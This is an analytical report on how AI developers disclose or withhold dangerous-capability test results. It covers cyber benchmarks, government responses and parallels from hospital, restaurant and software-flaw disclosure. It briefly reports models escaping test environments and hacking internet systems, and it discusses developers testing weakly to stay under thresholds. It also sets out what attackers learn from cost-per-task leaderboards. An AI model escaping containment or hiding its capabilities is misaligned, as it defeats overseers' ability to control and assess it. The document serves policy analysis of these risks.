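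The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If silence were as damaging as the unravelling argument implies, these companies would have kept disclosing to get ahead of one another. IBM scored 95, so extensive disclosure is possible, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and probably has less to fear from rivals learning how its models work.

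Omitting a comparison can have much the same effect as omitting a result. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini, because the human virologists took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. Even so, the fuller comparison shows a model at about the level of human experts, which readers could not have learned from the modest progress between models shown in Google's report.

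Outsiders can't always check the results that developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula added that similar practices are common among leading developers. Because the scores that couldn't be reproduced here were high, the concern is exaggeration more than concealment.

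### Testing only the version that refuses

Because refusals count as failures on a skills test, a developer can also get a low score by testing a model only with its safeguards on. Suppose a model can answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 85% of them. If it refuses easy and hard questions equally often, it will score 12%. That is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user can get out of the model, but it is little help in estimating what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards.

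Bowen and colleagues showed that models with similar knowledge of a dangerous subject can differ widely in how often they comply with requests about it. They tested four models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with about 400 multiple-choice questions, which were phrased harmlessly enough that the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered between 70% and 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. A test that used only the dangerous requests would have greatly underestimated o1's knowledge.

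When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the reports on models from 2024, they found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on. Google also let customers retrain the model on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta had summarized its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence that didn't make clear whether the safeguards were on. The omission mattered especially because Llama is an open-weight model, so users could remove its safeguards. Anthropic had tested a version that refused less often but hadn't reported how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards.

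Practice has improved since then. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the leading companies were testing "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic used such versions in its biology tests of Claude Opus 4.7. Meta published results for a helpful-only version of Muse Spark and concluded that the model was high-risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them, which shows readers how much the risk depends on the safeguards.

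### Telling concealment from legitimate secrecy

Some details of dangerous-capability tests should stay private. A full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, and published test questions can contaminate the test by ending up in models' training data. Companies that withhold these details are acting responsibly, but a company can give the same reasons for withholding results it simply wants to hide.

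*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, offers a practical way to separate the two. A developer may leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. Readers then know that somebody without a stake in the product has seen the details.

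This test gives fairly clear answers for the cases above. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons without giving an example. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, although publishing one with the dangerous parts blacked out would have shown readers whether the set was about recalling facts or planning an attack. The experts' scores missing from Google's report were already public, so security can't explain their absence. Security also doesn't require a company to hide whether its safeguards were on during a test, or whether it ran a test at all.

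None of these cases shows that a developer hid a dangerous capability because of a ranking. Most of the omissions could equally be due to haste, cost or fear of lawsuits. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have hidden dangers on purpose. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Until those deceptions came to light, outsiders would have had trouble telling them from ordinary incomplete reporting.

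### Do safety rules reward low scores?

Many safety rules take effect when a model does well on a test of dangerous capabilities, which gives its developer a reason to prefer a low score. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" but not "Critical" biological capability, partly because the model scored below preset thresholds on tests of laboratory work and biological design.

Suppose a rule requires costly safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test. A quick version of the test gives 55%, and a thorough one would give 65%. If the developer stops testing once it has the 55% result, it saves money on both the testing and the safeguards, and it doesn't have to deceive anybody.

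A rule can discourage weak testing by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule the danger out. A weak test leaves doubt, so the developer has to test thoroughly to avoid the safeguards. Meta added safeguards to Muse Spark because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological threat. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that the model needed strong protections. But developers usually decide for themselves whether they have ruled a danger out, which weakens the rule.

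The Future of Life Institute criticises companies for rarely setting numerical thresholds, and wants thresholds to be measurable. Measurable thresholds would make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company had followed its own rules, but the company would also know exactly which score to stay below. A numerical threshold therefore works much better if the rule also specifies how hard the testers must try, or if someone other than the company does the testing.

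Governments can give developers a much stronger reason to hide dangerous capabilities. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The order barred all foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Simula reports that Anthropic shut the model down for every user to comply. There is no sign that a benchmark score triggered the order. But other developers could see that a company can lose its market almost overnight because of a reputation for dangerous capability, which makes a low score more attractive. The US scheme for early government access uses a classified threshold, according to RUSI. Developers can't aim just below a number they don't know, although they could still try to make their models look as weak as possible.

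A low score can also accurately reflect a less dangerous model. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training, and judged the finished model roughly similar to its predecessor in that area. If a safety rule leads a developer to build a less dangerous model, the rule has worked. But a regulator couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the skill or the developer had tested it badly. It could find out more by giving an independent tester full access to the model, including permission to train it further, and seeing how easily the skill came back.

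## What governments, defenders and attackers learn from published scores

Hiding a result matters most if somebody outside the company would have acted on it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that publishing such results reduces the danger from AI even if it also speeds up AI development. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start ARC Evals, wrote the essay at the team's request. He was referring to the tasks that testers use, the scores of particular AI agents, and accounts of what the agents do well and badly. He didn't discuss rankings, but most of his argument applies to them.

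### Christiano's argument

People who underestimate AI take too few precautions. For example, a developer that underestimates what a thief could do with its model may guard it too lightly. Even a careful developer can fail if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought published results would correct such mistakes.

He also expected governments to react to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Unless a major incident got their attention first, that evidence would come largely from published information, and he thought it would affect policy more than it affected investment.

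Christiano's third premise is that publication mostly informs people outside the field. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so a legislator learns more from a test result than a developer does.

He believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. That ratio is not based on data, and he said the benefit in particular was hard to quantify.

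Part of the reason he put the cost so low is that faster progress now uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. He guessed that if better agents sped AI up by one day in 2023, about half a day would come back later. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can study real failures and governments pay attention. If r is the share of the day that comes back and v is the value of a later day compared with a present one, speeding up does no net harm when

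r × v ≥ 1

Christiano's guesses of 0.5 for r and 2 for v multiply to 1, which is break-even. He thought v could be much higher than 2, so he called the trade probably positive. But he was open to values of r anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and if r is 0.2, v has to be at least 5 to break even.

### How the premises hold up in 2026

The break-even calculation has held up least well. Christiano expected lost time to be regained later because companies were spending little on agents, which left easy improvements for later. They now spend heavily, so r is probably lower. Some of the powerful AI that he expected to make later days more valuable has also arrived, so a day lost in 2026 is no longer a small loss. Both changes make acceleration more harmful than he assumed, although it is unclear by how much.

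People still underestimate AI, and published scores can either correct or worsen this. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of how long a hacking task models can handle, measured by the hours of work it would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens (fragments of text), and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. A reader who saw only the lower figure would have badly underestimated the model.

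A test that is too hard can mislead in the same way. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the company's CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, but closed models began to solve it a few months later. The 0% scores were accurate, but they didn't show how close the models were to succeeding.

Christiano's premise about policy made an exception for major warning shots, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. Less extreme incidents have now happened. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) mentions cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments and broke into systems on the internet. A wave of critical software flaws in October became known as "Black October", and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026)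 treats it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Officials no longer need a benchmark to know that AI can hack, but they can still use one to measure how quickly the skill is spreading.

Anyone can now read the same published scores. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, both gave general readers AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Developers probably still learn less from such figures than other readers, because they can run their own tests. Some governments now test models privately too, so the outsiders who depend on publication are mainly legislators, smaller countries, independent researchers and companies with software to protect.

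Christiano considered only one downside, faster AI development, because he was mostly concerned with AI taking control from humans. For a hacking score, he would also have had to consider that criminals might read it.

### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, outsiders disagreed about whether the company was exaggerating. To check, Epoch AI used published scores from its fifteen or so cyber benchmarks, combining them into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals are wide, but both models were very probably ahead.

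Sceptics had pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on several tests. Epoch AI found two reasons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. On other tests, both models scored too close to the maximum to show a difference. On CyberGym, for example, about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them, so Epoch AI treated 95% as the maximum and suspected the true maximum was lower. It put the maximum on ExploitGym at 65%, because many of the 898 flaws can't be used to take full control of a program.

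All of this concerns exploiting flaws that testers had already found. Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding new flaws, but no unsaturated public benchmark covered that skill, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported by 21 organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in finding flaws was unclear.

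This check depended on exact scores, since Epoch AI had to correct for each test's maximum and measure how far apart the models were. Ranks would have been nearly useless, because a rank is the same whether the leader is ahead by one point or by thirty. The check also needed model names and versions to be labeled the same way in every publisher's results, and confusing two versions of Mythos Preview had already misled people.

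The check also didn't depend much on leaderboards. Epoch AI gives a public leaderboard as its source for only two of the benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, both nearly saturated. Most of the other scores came from research papers, companies' safety reports and published charts, although ExploitBench posts results by model on its website. Epoch AI would probably have reached the same conclusion without the two leaderboards, but it couldn't have done the check if developers and testers had stopped publishing scores.

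### How long defenders have to prepare

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how much preparation time defenders gain by having the best closed models first. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from beginner level to problems requiring ten or more years of experience. It also gave them ten attempts at its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

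The strongest open-weight model of June 2026 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models that were four months older. On the long attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so defenders had lost some of their head start.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based the title's figure on Epoch AI's index. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not quite independent because that index includes results from both AISI and Lyptus.

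Defenders can use the lag to estimate when an open-weight model will match a given closed one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of forecast because its measurements didn't show whether open-weight models would match April's unusually large jumps. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. That period runs from late March to late April and includes the Mythos Preview announcement, so a defender can't tell from the lag alone whether an open-weight equivalent has arrived.

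Defenders need to know what a particular open-weight model can do. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. On a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so on about 20. But it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. An attacker who could retry freely would care more about that one success than about the average, though on a real network failed attempts could set off alarms, which the simulation doesn't account for.

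Some defenders no longer have a head start on attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave an open-weight model Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A company that learns this has a good reason to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

Defenders can do all this without a ranking. They need the size of the gap, the release dates of the closed models, and a description of the skill. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows that little naming is necessary, because its main findings treat the American models as a group. It also puts models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one will solve it about 91% of the time. Readers can judge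 how serious a gap is from such a number without knowing which company leads.

The name of the open-weight model is more useful because a company may already be running it. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, which would matter to a business deciding whether to install the model.

### Whether a score has changed a government's decision

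There is no known clear case of a published score changing what a government did. The best candidates are American decisions from 2026, and all of them have better explanations.

In June, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) traces officials' growing concern to Anthropic's own warning about Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's technology council, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic and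 Amazon could both speak to officials directly.

A score may have played a small, indirect part in this, because Anthropic cited CyberGym in April. But the thousands of new flaws Anthropic reported must have worried officials more.

The US government has since arranged to rely on scores that nobody else sees. The June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration also declined to give key documents about the framework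 to a non-profit that had sued for them.

Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a month later, so the pause evidently had exceptions. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Even before the pause, its reports may have had little effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes.

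The closest thing to a counterexample is a non-binding warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June, the agencies urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. According to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, they believed that powerful hacking skills could no longer be kept from malicious users. AISI writes that the jumps it measured in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. Those measurements may well have contributed to the agencies' warning, but AISI is part of the British government and could have shared them privately.

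Private companies have tried to influence policy with rankings too. Booz Allen used its Cyber Weapon Index to call for a binding deadline for improving the defences of critical infrastructure. There is no sign so far that the index led to one.

This seriously weakens Christiano's premise about policy but doesn't refute it. Governments rarely explain their decisions in enough detail to show whether a score mattered, and published results could shape what officials believe long before they decide anything. Still, the American cases suggest that a government with its own testers and direct contact with companies gains little from publication. It needs an accurate score to compare with a threshold, and it can keep that score secret.

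Legislators and foreign governments are in a weaker position. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains a letter in which Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps businesses avoid unsafe products. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners. This may explain why Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI that month. If AISI can't test the newest closed models, it can't measure how far open-weight models trail them, and others' published scores become much more valuable to it.

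### What attackers gain

An attacker who used a leaderboard as a buyer's guide would look at cost as well as skill. The 26-fold difference near the top of BB Arena's list is the largest, but models with equal scores also differ a lot in cost per solved task:

| Tasks solved, out of 100 | Highest cost per solved task | Lowest cost per solved task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–22 | $41.97 | $1.59 | 26 |
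| 12 | $16.19 | $2.01 | 8 |
| 9 | $18.78 | $1.24 | 15 |
| 8 | $46.88 | $4.52 | 10 |
| 7 | $70.42 | $4.90 | 14 |

These costs include spending on the tasks each model failed. The cheap model in the first row processed more than six times as much text as the leader, but each piece of text cost far less.

Low prices also let attackers run a model again when it fails. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, told Johnson that cheaper models can overtake the best ones if users give them more time, which didn't work half a year earlier because the models lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. BB Arena's results suggest that a second attempt adds little. The cheap model solved 17 tasks on the first attempt and four more on a retry, about one in twenty of those it had failed. More attempts might add more, but some tasks are probably beyond the model.

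A capable attacker could learn most of this without the list, which would save them a few thousand dollars and some work. Developers publish their prices, and anyone can download an open-weight model and try it on practice targets. BB Arena's costs for all 20 ranked configurations total about $4,460, including about $1,000 for the nine open-weight ones. The attacker would also have to build the targets and the harness, but someone who breaks into networks for a living can do that. They would also learn more from targets that resemble the ones they mean to attack.

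A novice could not run that comparison, and might not be able to tell a working attack from a model's false claim of success. The leaderboard provides a shortlist that someone competent has checked. It may also steer novices away from well-known closed models, whose developers can monitor and ban users, towards models that run on private computers and rarely refuse. The cost and refusal columns and the open-weights label are more useful to a novice than the rank.

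However, removing BB Arena's list would not keep this information from novices. Wiz also shows costs beside its scores, and Johnson's article names several cheaper models that are good at hacking. AISI reported that on tasks both models solved every time, one closed model cost $12.50 per task and an open-weight model cost $0.28. A novice still has to find a harness and choose a target, although the RAND researchers' experience with Claude Code suggests that ready-made harnesses have made this much easier. It isn't known whether any attacker has picked a model from a leaderboard.

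Defenders can learn from published costs without knowing the models' names. If a company knows that some downloadable model can exploit this kind of flaw for less than $2, it knows that many more people can afford to attack it, and that it should stop relying on being too small to interest a skilled hacker. An attacker can do little with this information until they find out which model it is. A small business that wants to test its own website cheaply also needs the name, so withholding names makes it harder for some defenders to protect themselves.

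## What disclosure did in hospitals, restaurants, software security and virology

Nobody has measured how capability rankings affect AI developers, but hospitals and restaurants have had public grades for decades. Security researchers and virologists have argued for just as long about publishing findings that could help an attacker. These four fields provide the best available evidence on how disclosure affects the people it exposes, although that evidence applies only partly to AI.

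### Heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing the death rate of each hospital's heart bypass patients. New York added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, because a hospital that took the hardest cases would otherwise look the worst.

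A surgeon knows more about a patient than the adjustment can capture. The records may show that a patient has diabetes but not how bad it is. Suppose 20 of a surgeon's 100 patients are sicker than their records suggest. These 20 have a 10% chance of dying with the operation and a 15% chance without it, while the other 80 have a 2% chance of dying with it. If the surgeon operates on everybody, 3.6 patients die on average and the published death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns the 20 away, the published rate falls to 2%, but an average of 4.6 of the 100 patients die.

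Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this kind of selection in the records of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly, from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. The clever part of the design is that they followed two groups of patients. Surgeons can choose whom they give a bypass, but a hospital can hardly choose its heart-attack patients, who arrive as emergencies. If report cards led surgeons to avoid sick people, bypass patients should have become healthier while heart-attack patients did not. Dranove and colleagues used hospital spending in the year before treatment as a measure of how ill each group already was. From 1990 to 1994, it changed as follows:

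| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All states except New York and Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

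The sicker patients did worse. Among heart-attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point. Deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Healthier patients had more bypasses and gained a little from them. Average hospital spending rose by 3% to 4%, though the increase was not statistically significant when the comparison included only the neighbouring states.

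Earlier studies looked only at people who had the operation and concluded that report cards greatly improved care. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, they similarly found that deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point, which they attribute to the healthier mix of patients. So the published number improved even though the outcomes it was meant to improve got worse.

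One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, where care is probably better. Dranove and colleagues also warn against reading their results too negatively, because they could observe at most the first four years and hospitals may have improved their surgery later. They suggest grading hospitals on all patients with an illness, not only those who have an operation, which would leave less room to select patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this study and a later one that both patient selection and better quality appear only when the public can see the report cards.

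An AI developer that skips a test, or submits only the model it expects to do well, is being selective much as the surgeons were when they turned patients away. The suggested remedy also applies to AI, because a developer has little room to select if a tester examines every important model on release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But turning a patient away harms that patient directly, while a missing benchmark result harms people only if somebody would have acted on it. Surgeons also all want a low death rate, whereas a developer has reason to show customers high scores and regulators low ones.

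### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted for hygiene grades, and from January 16, 1998 inspectors left a grade card at every restaurant they visited. The card showed an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the numerical score for anything lower. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card immediately, while others let owners decide whether to display it for several months.

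In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined restaurant inspection results with tax records. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary. The small difference is consistent with the unravelling argument, since customers may suspect a restaurant that hides its card. But Jin and Leslie caution that owners in voluntary areas may have been preparing for compulsory display.

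Higher inspection scores after Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grade cards don't necessarily mean that kitchens became cleaner. A striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation or two to spare a restaurant a B. They therefore examined hospital admissions for food-related illness, which in 1998 fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. In their full analysis, they estimated that the cards reduced these admissions by about 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) estimated a 13.1% reduction in a companion study.

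This became one of the most influential results in the study of disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that participants cited the health finding in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. The three researchers had accepted the finding themselves. But while planning a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, with hospital admissions as an outcome, they found that admissions fluctuated too much for the trial to detect even a 20% effect, and they began to wonder how the effect had been visible in Los Angeles.

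Jin and Leslie's data on illness began in 1995. Ho and colleagues went back to 1983 for hospital admissions and to 1964 for salmonella, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the grades. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades at all, yet its salmonella cases per 100,000 people followed almost the same course:

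| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The model estimated that compulsory display reduced admissions there by about 24%, compared with 27% for Los Angeles in their version of the data. None of those other counties had changed its grading during the period, so the estimate evidently reflected the end of the outbreak.

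They also found a mistake in the model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. Done fully, the calculation is

effect = (food-related change in Los Angeles − food-related change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in Los Angeles − other digestive change elsewhere)

The original model assumed that admissions for food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food-related admissions were falling there while other digestive admissions were rising. Food-related admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, and other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of the restaurant grades is therefore roughly zero.

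Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in an article with the same title, that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They suggested that grades in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene throughout southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that this would require a local rule about window cards to take full effect within three months across ten counties and 55,000 square miles. The outbreak is the better explanation, especially since the decline began in 1994. But this doesn't rule out an effect of grades on health. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned in an earlier version of their paper that the improved designs couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect.

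The reanalysis did not challenge the findings on revenue and hygiene scores, and other work supports the idea that diners respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, in which posting hygiene scores online cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. An explicit warning on the worst of them cut it by a further 9%. But the grades are not always reliable. Research by Daniel Ho, summarised by the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

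AI leaderboards share several of these features. Sellers compete on a simple public grade once buyers notice it, and scores cluster around whatever cut-off matters. AI scores might cluster just below a regulator's danger threshold. The dispute over the outbreak is also a warning for anyone evaluating a leaderboard. If a hacking ranking launched as a wave of attacks was subsiding, people could easily credit the ranking with the decline.

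The comparison with restaurants fails because the risk falls on different people. Diners who choose a restaurant with an A protect themselves, while a company that buys the top-ranked hacking model gets a better tool and the danger falls mostly on others. Los Angeles also sent its own inspectors to more than 20,000 restaurants, whereas AI developers often report their own scores. There are also too few developers to provide much data for a study like Jin and Leslie's.

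### Disclosing software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can follow one of two established practices. Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw and that companies ignore private reports. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker privately, allowing time for a patch, and then publishing. Many researchers used to call this "responsible disclosure", a name that advocates of full disclosure disliked because it implied that their own practice was irresponsible.

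CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between the people who find software flaws and the companies that have to fix them. Its reasons for postponing publication of a flaw include that the company is still making good-faith progress on a fix, or that the flaw affects critical infrastructure. Its reasons to publish include that everybody known to use the software has received the patch. When the parties can't agree on a date, CERT/CC recommends asking a neutral third party.

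Publicly disclosing a vulnerability seems to make software companies patch it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used data from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure makes a company 137% more likely to release a patch. A company with a 10% chance of releasing one in a given week would have about a 24% chance after disclosure. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

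The data are old (2001 to 2003), though, and the result depends on the analysis. The Shape of Code (2016) replotted them, and the simple plot didn't show the expected advantage for public disclosure, possibly because people report the worst flaws privately and companies fix those first. Arora and colleagues did find that companies patched severe flaws faster, so an analysis that doesn't account for severity could easily miss an effect of publicity.

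It is harder to say whether disclosure also brings more attacks. In another 2006 paper, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than unpatched ones, whether the unpatched flaws were secret or public. When a company released a patch for a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. Attackers probably study the patch to find the flaw, then target people who haven't installed it. Releasing a patch therefore discloses the flaw, even if the company describes it only vaguely.

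Publishing a working attack is riskier than publishing a description. Two security firms, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2019, according to an article in SC Magazine. In the fairly rare cases where attack code became public before a patch, attackers gained a 47-day head start on defenders. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, releasing attack code early didn't make companies fix the problem any sooner. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, because they studied the companies that write patches, whose reputation is at stake, while the later research was about companies that install them.

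Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets fixed deadlines for coordinated disclosure. Since 2014, it has given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2021, it began waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing, so that users had time to install it. The team reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years before. The deadline probably contributed, but the industry was also getting faster at patching for other reasons.

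In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within a week of reporting it to the product's maker. The announcement names the product and its maker and gives the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but it doesn't describe the flaw. It is meant for companies that build other people's code into their products, such as phone manufacturers. These companies often learn of a patch late, which leaves their customers exposed for longer. With early notice, they can ask the maker about the fix and prepare to ship it.

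Google thinks these facts don't materially help an attacker. That is probably right for a large product like Windows, where somebody is always looking for flaws. For a small code library, the news that an expert has just found a serious flaw narrows the search a lot, and it helps an attacker more if they have an AI system that can search the whole library cheaply.

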